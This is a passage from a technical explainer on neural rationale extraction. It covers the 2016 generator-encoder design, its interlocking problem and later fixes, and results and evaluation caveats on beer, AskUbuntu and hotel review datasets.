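| Generator selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

If both networks have settled on sentence 2, the loss is 2. It would rise to 10 if only the generator switched to sentence 1, and to 20 if only the encoder did. They would have to switch together to reach the best result.

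Changing the generator gradually doesn't help either. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the generator selects sentence 1. The average loss is $20 - 19\pi$ with an encoder fitted to sentence 1, and $2 + 8\pi$ with one fitted to sentence 2. If we always use the encoder with the lower loss, the loss starts at 2 when $\pi$ is 0, rises to about 7.3 when $\pi$ is two-thirds, then falls to 1 when $\pi$ is 1. Training that starts with $\pi$ below two-thirds therefore reduces the loss by moving toward sentence 2, the worse choice.

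A real encoder could also learn a compromise between the sentences, but Yu and colleagues prove that once it has adapted as well as it can, the loss is still a concave function of the selection probabilities. Between two pure strategies, the loss therefore never falls below the straight line joining them. This follows because the average loss for any one encoder is linear in $\pi$, and the minimum of a set of linear functions is always concave. Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the trap, since it only improves the estimate of a gradient that points the wrong way. Yu and colleagues conclude that earlier training fixes, including Gumbel-softmax, don't solve interlocking either.

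Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a second encoder that reads the entire text through soft attention. The generator's output serves both as the attention weights for this encoder and as the selection probabilities for the original one. Every sentence with some attention weight reaches the second encoder, so it is also trained on sentences that the mask leaves out. Under certain assumptions its loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. However, this loss is usually lowest when attention is spread over several sentences, because more text provides more information. A further term in the loss therefore penalises differences between the two encoders' predictions. The generator learns only from the attention encoder's error and this term. After training, Yu and colleagues discard the attention encoder, so the final prediction uses only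 the selected words.

To test the remedy, they caused interlocking on purpose. They first trained the original encoder on only the first sentence of each beer review, which usually describes the beer's appearance, for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data. They then trained the full model to classify reviews by aroma or palate. The words that people had marked lay in the first sentence in at most 0.5% of the test reviews. The F1 score below combines precision (the share of selected words that people had marked) with recall (the share of marked words that the model selected), and 100 is perfect.

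| Aspect and passes on first sentences | F1, 2016 design | F1, A2R | First sentence selected, 2016 design | First sentence selected, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Aroma, 15 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 31.2% | 35.7% |
| Aroma, 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| Palate, 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 63.9% | 27.5% |
| Palate, 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 | 83.1% | 58.0% |
| Palate, 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 97.0% |

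The longer the encoder had been trained on first sentences, the harder it was for the 2016 design to switch to other sentences, as the theory predicts. A2R usually did much better, but it failed completely on palate after 20 training passes. Yu and colleagues then removed the term that ties the two encoders together. In theory, this should have prevented interlocking altogether, but the model still selected the first sentence 97.3% of the time. They suspect the heavily trained encoder had become so confident that its gradients were close to zero.

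With ordinary training, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but made almost no difference for appearance (72.8 to 72.9). Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to less interlocking. When they trained the 2016 design on aroma or palate, it selected remarks about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews for the first seven passes. But A2R also avoids training the generator with the noisy REINFORCE gradient, as Yu and colleagues mention, and this could account for part of the improvement. The experiment with first sentences is better evidence for interlocking, because noise alone wouldn't explain why the 2016 design got steadily worse with more training on the wrong sentence.

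Dai and Goebel describe the same difficulty as a "chicken and egg" problem, in which neither network can improve until the other is good. They found it worse for small networks. They therefore train a large model first, then train a small one to imitate its selection probabilities and predictions while also learning from the labels. On film reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, this raised the accuracy of their smallest text model from 86.3% to 89.2%. The same network reached 87.7% when it read the whole review.

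Dai and Goebel measured accuracy but not agreement with human annotations, which they consider an unfair test of a model that has picked up real biases in its data. Their results therefore don't show whether the small model selected words that a person would recognise as reasons. The large model also learned in the usual way, with a generator and an encoder trained together, so if those two had learned to select poor words, the small model would have learned to select them too.

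## What did the 2016 experiments find?

Lei and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was predicting ratings from beer reviews, where they could compare the selected words with labels that people had given to each sentence. The second was finding similar questions on AskUbuntu, a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Nobody had marked the important words in these questions, so the researchers measured how well a search worked using only the selected words.

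### The beer reviews

The reviews come from BeerAdvocate, a website where users review beers and rate their look, smell, taste and feel, as well as each beer overall. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky collected 1,586,259 reviews by 33,387 users, covering 66,051 beers, in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012). Lei and colleagues call look "appearance" and feel "palate".

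McAuley and colleagues needed labelled sentences to test a model for identifying which aspect each sentence of a review discusses. They first paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, to label 9,245 sentences from 1,000 reviews. The workers agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 30% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The researchers then hired two people who had correctly answered some simple questions about beer, and both labelled all 1,000 reviews. The two chose the same label for about 94% of the sentences, giving a kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

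Lei and colleagues used 994 of these reviews as their test set. A label gives the aspect a sentence discusses, but not which of its words justify the rating. A typical review has about 145 words in nine sentences, or around 16 words per sentence, so the labels are much coarser than the masks.

### Finding reviews with mixed ratings

People who like how a beer smells usually like how it tastes too. The average correlation between any two of the five ratings is 63.5%, and it reaches 79.1% between taste and the overall rating. A model can therefore predict the rating for one aspect from remarks about another. For example, McAuley and colleagues found that "skunky", a word about smell, was among the strongest predictors of a one-star rating for every aspect.

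Lei and colleagues reduced this problem by training on a *decorrelated subset* for each aspect, a selection of reviews in which that aspect's rating is less correlated with the other ratings. To build the subset for appearance, they fitted a linear regression that predicted a review's appearance rating from its other four ratings alone. They then picked the reviews with the largest prediction errors, and stopped when adding more made the correlation rise sharply.

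Suppose one reviewer gives a beer four stars for everything, and another gives five stars for appearance and two for everything else. The regression would predict about four stars for the first beer's appearance, which is nearly right, so that review is excluded. For the second beer's appearance it would predict a rating much closer to two than to five, so that review is included. To predict the five stars from the text, a model has to use the remarks about appearance, because the rest of the review is mostly criticism.

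Each subset contains 80,000 to 90,000 reviews, or between 5% and 6% of the full collection. Lei and colleagues set aside 10,000 for development, using them to compare training runs but not to train the model. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 50% after the selection. An earlier model by McAuley and colleagues tended to merge taste with smell. The two ratings are highly correlated, and reviewers use similar words for both.

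The selection has drawbacks. It favours any review with an unexpected rating, including those where the reviewer clicked the wrong number of stars. The test reviews did not go through the same filter, so the experiment tests how well a model trained on unusual reviews selects words from ordinary ones. The method also needs ratings for several aspects of each beer, so it would not work on texts with only one label each.

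### How accurate were the predictions?

Before training the generator and encoder together, Lei and colleagues tested how well an encoder could predict all the ratings from full reviews. They compared their recurrent convolution with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the most common recurrent unit at the time, and with a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear model over single words and word pairs. The last column below gives the typical error in stars, which is the square root of the mean squared error multiplied by five.

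| Model | Reviews used | Weights | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 260,000 | 2.5 million | 0.0154 | 0.62 stars |
| SVM | 1,580,000 | 7.3 million | 0.0100 | 0.50 stars |
| LSTM | 260,000 | 644,000 | 0.0094 | 0.48 stars |
| Recurrent convolution | 260,000 | 323,000 | 0.0087 | 0.47 stars |

Both networks were more accurate than an SVM trained on six times as many reviews. The recurrent convolutional network was only slightly more accurate than the LSTM but needed half as many weights, so Lei and colleagues chose it for the joint model. They used two layers with 200-dimensional hidden states.

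These errors are for encoders that read the full text. Testing whether rationales are sufficient also requires the error of an encoder that reads only the selected words. Lei's thesis reports this for beer reviews, though the 2016 paper doesn't. He trained the recurrent version on about 220,000 reviews to predict all the ratings at once, and varied the two penalties to get different selection rates. Even with few words selected, the error was close to that of the full-text encoder. According to his thesis slides, it was still clearly lower than the SVM's.

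This is good evidence that a small part of a review can be enough to predict its ratings. However, these models selected one rationale for all the ratings together and did not use the decorrelated subsets. Lei and colleagues used differently trained models when they compared rationales with the sentence labels. Neither the paper nor the thesis compares the errors of those models with the errors of a full-text encoder trained on the same reviews.

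The slides also include results for the pathology reports, which the 2016 paper leaves out. Lei trained models to decide whether a report showed a particular finding, using several thousand reports for each finding. The F-score was 98% for invasive ductal carcinoma, 97% for lobular carcinoma in situ and 84% for lymphovascular invasion, the spread of a tumour into lymph or blood vessels. The slides give no scores for a model that reads the whole report, so we can't tell whether restricting the models to a rationale made their predictions less accurate.

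### Did the models select the right sentences?

For each aspect, Lei and colleagues trained a generator and an encoder on the decorrelated subset and measured the precision of the rationales, the percentage of selected words that lie in sentences about that aspect. They compared the results with those of the SVM, which selected the words and word pairs with the highest weights until it had enough words, and the attention model, which selected the words with the highest attention weights.

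The comparison is only fair at similar selection rates, because a method that selects fewer words can choose only the ones it ranks highest. Lei and colleagues adjusted $\lambda_1$, the penalty for each selected word, until both versions of the generator selected about the same share of the text. They then limited the SVM and the attention model to a similar share. The table shows precision, with the selection rate in brackets.

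| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3% (13%) | 21.6% (7%) | 24.9% (7%) |
| Attention | 80.6% (13%) | 88.4% (7%) | 65.3% (7%) |
| Generator, independent selection | 94.8% (13%) | 93.8% (7%) | 79.3% (7%) |
| Generator, recurrent selection | 96.3% (14%) | 95.1% (7%) | 80.2% (7%) |

For appearance, recurrent selection picks about 20 words (14%) from a review of average length, and fewer than one of them would be in the wrong sentence. Attention picks 19 words, of which nearly four would be in the wrong sentence. For palate, the rationale is about ten words long, and two would be in the wrong sentence, compared with three or four for attention. The introduction to the 2016 paper gives the results for appearance, where 96% of the selected words are in the right sentence, compared with 81% for attention and 38% for the SVM. The lead over attention is largest for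 this aspect, and is less than seven percentage points for smell.

The SVM probably did so badly because it ignores context. A word like "nice" predicts a high rating for every aspect, and a linear model gives it the same weight in a sentence about colour as in one about mouthfeel.

The thesis gives precision at other selection rates for appearance:

| Words selected | SVM | Attention | Independent selection | Recurrent selection |
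|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.9% | 89.1% | – | – |
| 5–7% | 44.7% (at 7%) | 84.1% (at 7%) | 97.4% (at 6%) | – |
| 12–14% | 38.3% (at 13%) | 77.1% (at 13%) | 94.9% (at 13%) | 96.3% (at 14%) |
| 16–17% | 35.1% (at 17%) | 71.6% (at 17%) | 92.9% (at 16%) | 91.2% (at 16%) |

When attention selects 1% of a review, it picks only the one or two words with the highest weights, and 89.1% of these are in sentences about appearance. A generator that selected 6% of the text, or about nine words, reached 97.4%. So the low precision of attention is not just a result of having to select more words than it has good candidates for. (The thesis gives attention 77.1% at a selection rate of 13%, while the table of main results in both the paper and the thesis has 80.6%. Lei does not explain the difference, but the generator is well ahead in either case.)

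It is less clear which version of the generator is better. In the main results, recurrent selection is ahead by 0.9 to 1.5 points, but at a selection rate of 16% for appearance, independent selection is ahead by 1.7. Lei and colleagues report a single number for each case and don't say how much it varies between training runs, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" presents the generator's lead over the attention model as a sign of the potential of "directly modeling rationales as explicit extraction". But the experiment can't show that explicit extraction explains the difference, because the generator was also trained with penalties for long and scattered selections, and the attention model wasn't. An attention model with a similar incentive to focus on a few phrases might have come closer, especially since the sentence labels count every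 word of a phrase as correct if the phrase is in the right sentence.

Appearance may also be an easy aspect to find. *EDUCE* (2019) describes a model that learns to group passages into concepts without concept labels. When trained on 260,000 of the preprocessed beer reviews to predict all five ratings at once, it learned a concept that had a precision of 97.09% for appearance. This isn't a direct comparison, because the concept was one of several and could only be matched to appearance using the sentence labels. But it suggests that remarks about a beer's colour and foam are distinctive enough for quite different models to pick out.

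### Choosing when to stop training

The precision of a rationale changes during training, so the result depends on which version of the model one keeps. Lei and colleagues kept the version from the pass through the data with the lowest value of the training objective on the development reviews. This value depends only on the ratings and the penalties, so the same method can be used without any labelled sentences.

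"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" plots this loss for smell over about 100 training passes, alongside precision on the test reviews. Precision was low at first and rose after a few passes, even though the training objective doesn't use the sentence labels. The thesis slides also show curves for palate.

In the plot for smell, the cost axis runs from 0.03 to 0.06. With the penalties that Lei and colleagues used, a ten-word rationale in two phrases would add only about 0.005 to the cost, so most of it must be prediction error, which is several times the full-text encoder's error of 0.0087. At least part of the gap must come from the reviews, which are in the subset because their smell ratings are unusual.

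Lei and colleagues also give examples of the rationales, including some from a review that describes a stout under a separate heading for each aspect. For appearance, the model selected phrases such as "nice dark brown with a tan colored head", and for palate it selected "relatively thick", "very smooth" and "not much carbonation". For smell, it selected "like a more guinness-y guinness really", which is about the right aspect but would tell most readers little about whether the reviewer liked it.

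### Finding similar questions on AskUbuntu

A question on AskUbuntu has a title and a body. In the 167,765 questions that Lei, Joshi and colleagues (2015) used in *Semi-supervised Question Retrieval with Gated Convolutions*, titles average 6.7 words and bodies 59.7. Much of a typical body is irrelevant to the question. In one of the paper's examples, a user who wants to boot Ubuntu from a USB stick also mentions the make of the computer and when they bought it.

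The model trained on 16,391 pairs of questions that forum users had marked as similar. These marks were too incomplete for testing. In a sample the researchers checked, 79% of the marked pairs really were similar, but users had marked only 5% of all the similar pairs. The researchers took 400 questions, half for development and half for testing, and used BM25, a standard formula for matching words, to find 20 candidates for each. Experts then judged all 8,000 pairs. On average, a test question had 5.5 similar questions among its 20 candidates.

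For this task, the encoder turns a question into a vector instead of a rating. The similarity $s(q, p)$ between two questions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For a question $q$ with a similar question $p^+$, training minimises

$$\max_{p}\left\{\, s(q,p) - s(q,p^+) + \delta(p,p^+) \,\right\}$$

where $p$ ranges over $p^+$ and a set of random questions from the forum, and $\delta$ is a small constant for the random questions and zero for $p^+$. The loss is zero if $p^+$ is more similar to $q$ than every random question is, by a margin of at least $\delta$. Otherwise, it depends on the random question that comes closest. In the rationale model, this loss takes the place of the squared error, and the penalties for length and contiguity stay the same.

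Lei and colleagues had no labels for the words or sentences that state a user's actual problem, so they judged rationales by search results. They assumed that a small part of a question should be enough to represent it, and that a better rationale would therefore produce a better search. This mainly tests whether a rationale is sufficient, so a rationale could score well without looking like a good summary to a person, as long as the encoder had learned to use it.

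The measure is *mean average precision* (MAP). Suppose three of the 20 candidates are similar to the question, and the model ranks them first, third and sixth. The share of candidates up to each of these positions that are similar is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which averages 72%. MAP is the mean of this average over all the test questions. A random order would give a MAP of about 37%.

For each version of the generator, Lei and colleagues report the run with the highest development score and one that selects about 10% of the text, or seven words. They compare these runs with encoders given only the title or only the body.

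| Text used | Share of words | Development MAP | Test MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full title | 10.1% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Full body | 89.9% | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| Independent selection, short | 9.7% | 55.7% | 53.6% |
| Independent selection, best in development | 19.7% | 56.3% | 52.6% |
| Recurrent selection, short | 11.6% | 56.1% | 54.6% |
| Recurrent selection, best in development | 32.8% | 56.5% | 55.6% |

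Lei and colleagues report that the rationales reach a MAP of up to 56.5%, "getting close to using the titles". That figure is a development score, from a run they picked because its development score was the highest. On the test questions, the same run scored 55.6%, which is 2.6 points above the full body and 4.4 points below the title. It used a third of the body's words, over three times as many as the title. They also claim that the rationales outperform full bodies, which is true of three of the four runs on the test questions. The exception is the independent run with the best development score, which was slightly worse than the full body.

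Lei's thesis lists 41 runs with different settings, with test scores from 46.0% to 55.6%. Only 11 beat an encoder that read the full body. The average was 50.8% for independent selection and 52.6% for recurrent selection, so a typical run did slightly worse than the full-body encoder. Two recurrent runs both selected 32.8% of the words, but one scored 53.2% and the other 55.6%. That difference is almost as large as the best run's lead over the full-body encoder.

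Recurrent selection had a clearer advantage here than on beer reviews. It selected more words in some runs, but even among runs that selected less than 20% of the text, it averaged 52.4%, 1.6 points more than independent selection.

The full body is also a weak baseline, because the encoder that read it did not see the title, while the generator could select words from both the title and the body. Selecting only the title every time would have used about 10% of the words, and an encoder trained on titles scored 60.0%. None of the 41 runs came within four points of that score. The generator evidently did not learn to select only the title, although the title is short, contiguous and more useful for the search than anything the generator selected.

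Results from Lei, Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model could do better than it does with titles alone, which Lei and colleagues call an upper bound. With the same kind of recurrent unit, Lei, Joshi and colleagues scored 58.2% on the test questions using titles alone and 60.7% using titles and bodies, so the bodies contain useful information that the titles lack. The rationale paper gives no score for titles and bodies, although this is the full text that a sufficient rationale should be able to replace. If the two papers' scores are comparable, the best rationale run is about five points below the 60.7% score. It is also no better than BM25, which scored 56.0% by matching words. The comparison is approximate because the models differ and the versions of the data may differ too. Lei, Joshi and colleagues updated their results after removing "possible duplicate" notices, which contained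 the title of a similar question, from some of the questions.

In the rationale paper's examples, the generator selected text other than the title, including some error messages. Error messages rarely appear in titles but can help identify people with the same problem. However, in the question about booting from a USB stick, Lei, Joshi and colleagues count the error message among the irrelevant details, and the similar question doesn't mention it.

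## What does precision against annotated sentences measure?

The best-known result for the beer reviews is the 96% precision for appearance. With $S$ for the set of words a model selects and $A$ for the set of words in sentences labelled with the target aspect, precision, recall and F1 are

$$P = \frac{|S \cap A|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap A|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|S \cap A|}{|S|+|A|}$$

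A 100-word review might have one 18-word sentence about appearance. If a model selects ten words and nine of them are in that sentence, its precision is 9/10 = 90%, its recall is 9/18 = 50%, and its F1 is about 64%, whichever nine words they are. Punctuation marks count as words in the data, so a model that selected ten commas and articles from the sentence would score higher on all three measures, with a precision of 100%, a recall of 56% and an F1 of 71%.

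Models sometimes select punctuation. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, which it describes as cherry-picked, where the 2016 design selected only a full stop. Under this score, a full stop is correct if it ends a sentence about the right aspect.

### Topic and opinion

The labels record only the topic of each sentence, whereas McAuley and colleagues' model separates topic from opinion. In "medium thick body with low carbonation", "body" shows that the phrase is about palate, or how the beer feels, and "thick" gives an opinion of it. A rationale consisting of "body" and "carbonation" would have perfect precision for palate, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the reviewer liked the beer. Some phrases also cover two aspects, such as "stale hops, but a velvety body", where the reviewer criticises the taste and praises the feel. If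 the sentence is labelled only for taste, "velvety body" counts as a mistake in a rationale for palate.

Chang and colleagues separated the two in a test with human readers. They compared a rebuilt version of the 2016 design with their own model, which learns to select different words for positive and negative labels. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw only the selected words and guessed the aspect and whether its rating was positive or negative. Random guesses would be right 33% of the time for the aspect and 50% for the sentiment.

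Precision seems to be a reasonable guide to whether a rationale is about the right aspect, but a poor guide to whether it conveys the sentiment. For aroma, the 2016 design had higher precision than the other model (70.5% against 50.3%), and workers identified the aspect from its rationales more often (70% against 48%) but the sentiment less often (72% against 81%). For palate, the two models had similar precision (53.1% and 56.6%), and workers identified the aspect about equally often (80% and 75%), but they identified the sentiment less often from the 2016 design's rationales (61% against 85%). The comparison is loose because the workers saw equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, while the reviews with sentence labels are nearly all positive.

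The labelled sentences can contain words that count against the rating. Chang and colleagues found that sentences about aroma often mix praise and criticism. If a model selects only the praise to explain a high rating, it misses part of the annotation and its recall falls. Labels for whole sentences also favour methods that select long passages. In *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (2022), the method that scored worst against the beer labels can select only single words, and the paper attributes its low score to this limit.

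### A test with only one aspect

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* points out that beer reviews often give a clear opinion of each aspect in a single sentence. A generator can therefore nearly solve the task by finding the sentence on the right topic, which usually gives the encoder enough information to predict the rating. For appearance, a model might not even need to identify the topic, because reviewers usually describe the beer's looks first.

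The paper's harder test removes the other aspects. Many reviewers put headings such as "appearance:" or "a:" before their remarks. The researchers treated any word that appeared before a colon more than 400 times as a marker. They then extracted the text between "appearance:" or "a:" and the next marker, and labelled each extract positive or negative according to the review's appearance rating. This gave 12,000 extracts for training, 1,362 for development and 1,695 for testing. An encoder that read whole extracts was 87.1% accurate, compared with 87.6% for one that read full reviews, so the automatic extraction seems to have added little noise.

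One extract describes a "dark-brown/black color with a huge tan head" and the thick foam left on the glass. All of it is about appearance, so any selection from it would have a precision of 100%, even though a model has to select "huge tan head" over "color with a" to do well.

Precision is useless here, so the researchers limited rationales to an average of eight words in four pieces and trained one encoder on the selected words and another on the rest. A good rationale should make the first encoder accurate and the second inaccurate. With randomly selected words, the first encoder's accuracy was 74.3% and the second's was 83.1%. With the 2016 design, they were 81.4% and 74.6%.

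Two people also read the extracts with the rationales masked. They guessed the sentiment, then said whether the remaining words had been enough to judge it. They had to guess first because people asked only the second question may say "unknown" to save time. If the rationales contain every useful word, the guesses should be right about half the time. For the 2016 design they were right 63.5% of the time, so its rationales had missed some useful words.

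### Recall and the selection rate

Lei and colleagues reported precision without recall, although a model can often raise its precision by selecting fewer words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reported both, but measured precision with 10% of the words selected and recall with 20%, because about 18% of the words were in sentences about appearance. Chang and colleagues then reported precision, recall and F1 together at about 10%, and Liu and colleagues did so at 10%, 20% and 30%. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) fixes the number of words instead of the percentage. For beer reviews, its models select one continuous passage of 10, 20 or 30 words.

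These three measures are less independent than they look. Let $s$ be the selection rate and $a$ the share of the text that lies in the labelled sentences. If we pool the words of all the reviews, the share of the text that is both selected and labelled equals $P \times s$ and also $R \times a$, so

$$R = \frac{s}{a}\,P, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2s}{s+a}\,P$$

At a fixed selection rate, the model with the highest precision also has the highest recall and F1. Recall still shows how much of the labelled text a short rationale leaves out.

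Selection rates never match exactly, and small differences can change the ranking. When Liu and colleagues added their method to the 2016 design, precision for palate fell from 68.6% to 66.3%, but F1 rose from 58.7% to 62.0%. The selection rate also rose, from 9.3% to 10.9%. At the old rate, with precision still at 66.3%, the new model would have scored an F1 of only about 57%.

The equations also limit the possible scores. If 18.5% of the text is about appearance and a model selects 10% of the text, recall cannot exceed 54%, even if every selected word is correct. If it selects 30%, precision cannot exceed 62% for appearance or 41% for palate, which takes up less of a typical review. This may be why *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022) found that precision fell faster for palate than for other aspects as rationales grew longer.

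### Which reviews have annotations

Lei and colleagues predicted ratings as numbers, but most later papers turned the task into classification. On the scale from 0 to 1, they count ratings of 0.4 or below as negative and 0.6 or above as positive, and leave out the reviews in between. Liu and colleagues list what remains of the annotated beer reviews, along with the annotated hotel reviews that later papers also use. The last two columns below give the best scores any model could achieve by selecting exactly 10% of the words.

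| Aspect | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Words annotated | Highest possible recall | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 923 | 13 | 18.5% | 54% | 70% |
| Beer: aroma | 848 | 29 | 15.6% | 64% | 78% |
| Beer: palate | 785 | 20 | 12.4% | 81% | 89% |
| Hotel: location | 104 | 96 | 8.5% | 100% | 92% |
| Hotel: service | 101 | 99 | 11.5% | 87% | 93% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 99 | 101 | 8.9% | 100% | 94% |

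Only 13 of the 936 reviews for appearance are negative. A classifier that always answered "positive" would be right 98.6% of the time, so accuracy on these reviews is nearly meaningless. Similarly, a model that selected perfectly in the positive reviews and chose only wrong words in the negative ones would still have a precision of about 98.6%. The beer scores are therefore almost useless for judging whether a model can find the reasons for a low rating, even though later papers train on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

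The hotel reviews are much better balanced, and Chang and colleagues say the annotations on them explain why the reviewer gave a particular rating. That is closer to what a rationale is supposed to be. But there are only 200 reviews per aspect, so a few unusual ones can affect the result.

Small test sets also make it hard to choose a model's settings fairly. Chang and colleagues thought their annotated sets were too small to split into one part for choosing settings and another for testing. They tried five values for each setting and, among runs within two percentage points of the target selection rate, reported the best score on the annotated reviews. The annotations weren't used in training, but they affected which run the paper reports, so the published scores are probably somewhat too high. Bastings and colleagues avoided this by choosing models by validation loss, which doesn't depend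 on the sentence labels.

### Agreement with people

Precision measures plausibility, because it compares the text the model selected with the text people marked. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also classes this kind of comparison as a measure of plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues write that agreement with human rationales doesn't establish whether the model relied on those words. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human labels, because an explanation should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and human labels reflect what people think the model *should* have used.

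Suppose a model predicts a low appearance rating for a beer because the reviewer complained about the smell. A rationale that quotes the complaint is faithful but has zero precision. A rationale that quotes a remark about the colour would have 100% precision, even if the remark had no effect on the prediction.

The second case is harder to produce with the 2016 design, because the encoder receives only the selected words. High precision shows that nearly all of the encoder's input came from sentences about the right aspect, but not how the encoder used those words or what else in the review led the generator to select them. There is also no agreed test of faithfulness to use instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the existing tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and calls faithfulness "an open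 validation problem".

Precision is still worth using, partly because once the labels exist, a program can compute it for any model that selects words, without new human judges. *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (2019) notes that reviews have no gold standard for explanations, and uses the same 994 beer reviews for its comparison. The labels are also unusually consistent. The two beer experts had a kappa of 0.93, whereas DeYoung and colleagues report 0.71 for people marking the reasons in film reviews and 0.62 for those marking the evidence for answers to yes-or-no questions. People seem to find it easier to agree on what a sentence is about than on which words justify a conclusion.

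The 2016 design learned without the sentence annotations, so its high precision can't come from imitating the annotators. Its precision was much higher than that of both the SVM and the attention model. Random selection would have a precision of about 18.5% for appearance.

Precision can also reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy. *Invariant Rationalization* trained models on beer reviews whose ratings for different aspects were highly correlated, and had them select ten words to predict the rating for appearance. The 2016 design and the paper's own model had nearly the same accuracy on the validation reviews (75.2% and 75.7%), but their precision was 13.5% and 49.5%. The 2016 design was slightly worse than random selection at finding remarks about appearance.

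## How has it performed when rebuilt by others and tried on hotel reviews?

When other researchers rebuilt the 2016 design, it usually selected fewer of the right words than Lei and colleagues had reported. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* came closest to the original 96% precision for appearance. Its rebuilt model reached 90.1% on the original task of predicting the rating, selecting 10% of the words. Precision fell to 86.1% when the model instead predicted only whether the rating was high.

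### Why a rating is easier to explain than a label

The paper's explanation is that ratings provide finer supervision. Suppose one reviewer gives a beer's appearance five stars for a "huge tan head" and another gives three and a half for a "decent head", which are 1.0 and 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the generator selects only "head" from both reviews, the encoder receives the same input for each, and its best prediction is 0.85. The squared error is 0.0225 per review, as large as the 2016 length penalty for 75 words, so also selecting "huge tan" and "decent" can reduce the error by much more than it adds to the penalty. With a yes-or-no label, both reviews are positive, so treating them alike adds no error and training gives the generator no incentive to select the words that distinguish them.

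The label may not account for the whole four-point drop. The researchers also balanced the numbers of positive and negative reviews, which changed the training data, and they report only one figure for each task.

The yes-or-no task does make it possible to measure how much accuracy the model loses by reading only the rationale, which Lei and colleagues did not do for their single-aspect models. An encoder that read full reviews was right 87.6% of the time. The rebuilt model was right 82.1% of the time with 10% of the words and 83.9% with 20%. With the same shares of words chosen at random, accuracy was 65.7% and 72.3%. The rationales therefore kept most of the useful information.

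### Why later beer scores are lower still

Most later papers use the yes-or-no task. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the design with selection rates close to the share of words in the annotated sentences. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trained it five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu and colleagues), which has the same first author, tested it at several selection rates. The table shows precision, with the selection rate in brackets.

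| Version | Task | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, recurrent selection | Rating | 96.3% (14%) | 95.1% (7%) | 80.2% (7%) |
| *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* | Rating | 90.1% (10%) | – | – |
| *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* | Label | 86.1% (10%) | – | – |
| Chang and colleagues | Label | 72.0% (12%) | 70.5% (11%) | 53.1% (10%) |
| *FR* | Label | 72.0% (19%) | 59.0% (15%) | 63.1% (13%) |
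| *Breaking Free from MMI*, mean of five runs | Label | 75.0% (15%) | 67.0% (15%) | – |
| *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* | Label | 69.3% (10%) | 81.3% (10%) | 68.6% (9%) |

It would be wrong to read the last rows as failed replications, because none of these papers repeated the 2016 experiment. Chang and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable with the original ones because they changed the labels. By 2025, almost everything else had changed as well:

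| | Original, 2016 | *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the encoder predicts | Rating from 0 to 1 | Positive or negative |
| Networks | Recurrent convolution | Gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM |
| Training the generator | REINFORCE | Gumbel-softmax |
| Unselected words | Deleted | Replaced with zeros |
| Control of length | Charge for each selected word | Penalty for missing a target selection rate |
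| Reviews per aspect | 80,000–90,000, including 10,000 for development | 27,304–33,782 for training, half of them positive |
| Selection rate | 7–14% | 9–10% |

The selection rate can't explain the drop for appearance, since the later model selected fewer words, which should have made high precision easier. It may explain part of the drop for aroma and palate, where the later model selected more. The change of label is the only difference that any of these papers tested separately, so it is unclear how much each of the others contributed to the rest of the gap.

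Chance also affects the results, at least for aroma. Across the five runs in *Breaking Free from MMI*, the standard deviation of precision was 0.5 points for appearance but 12.1 for aroma. With that much variation, two runs of the same model could easily differ by 15 points. Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for all their text experiments. Their model's precision for aroma was 81.3% when it selected 10% of the words but 43.6% when it selected 21%. In a 100-word review, that would be about eight correct words out of 10 and nine out of 21, so selecting eleven more words would add only about one correct word. The drop in precision may be due more to a bad run than to the higher selection rate.

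Tuning also affects the results. In *FR*, the rationales usually improved when the encoder's learning rate was lower than the generator's, and were best when it was about a fifth as high. All these papers rebuilt the 2016 design as a baseline for their own methods, so low scores call for some caution. However, Liu and colleagues say they chose the learning rate by tuning the 2016 design and then used the same rate for their own method.

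### Hotel reviews

The hotel reviews come from a TripAdvisor dataset that Wang, Lu and Zhai published in 2010. Researchers began using the reviews to study rationales in 2018, when Bao and colleagues asked five students to mark rationales in 200 reviews for each of three aspects: location, service and cleanliness. The students highlighted short, coherent passages that were enough to support the label, and could change a label they thought was wrong. Of the roughly 150 words in an average review, they marked an average of 13 for location and cleanliness and 17 or 18 for service.

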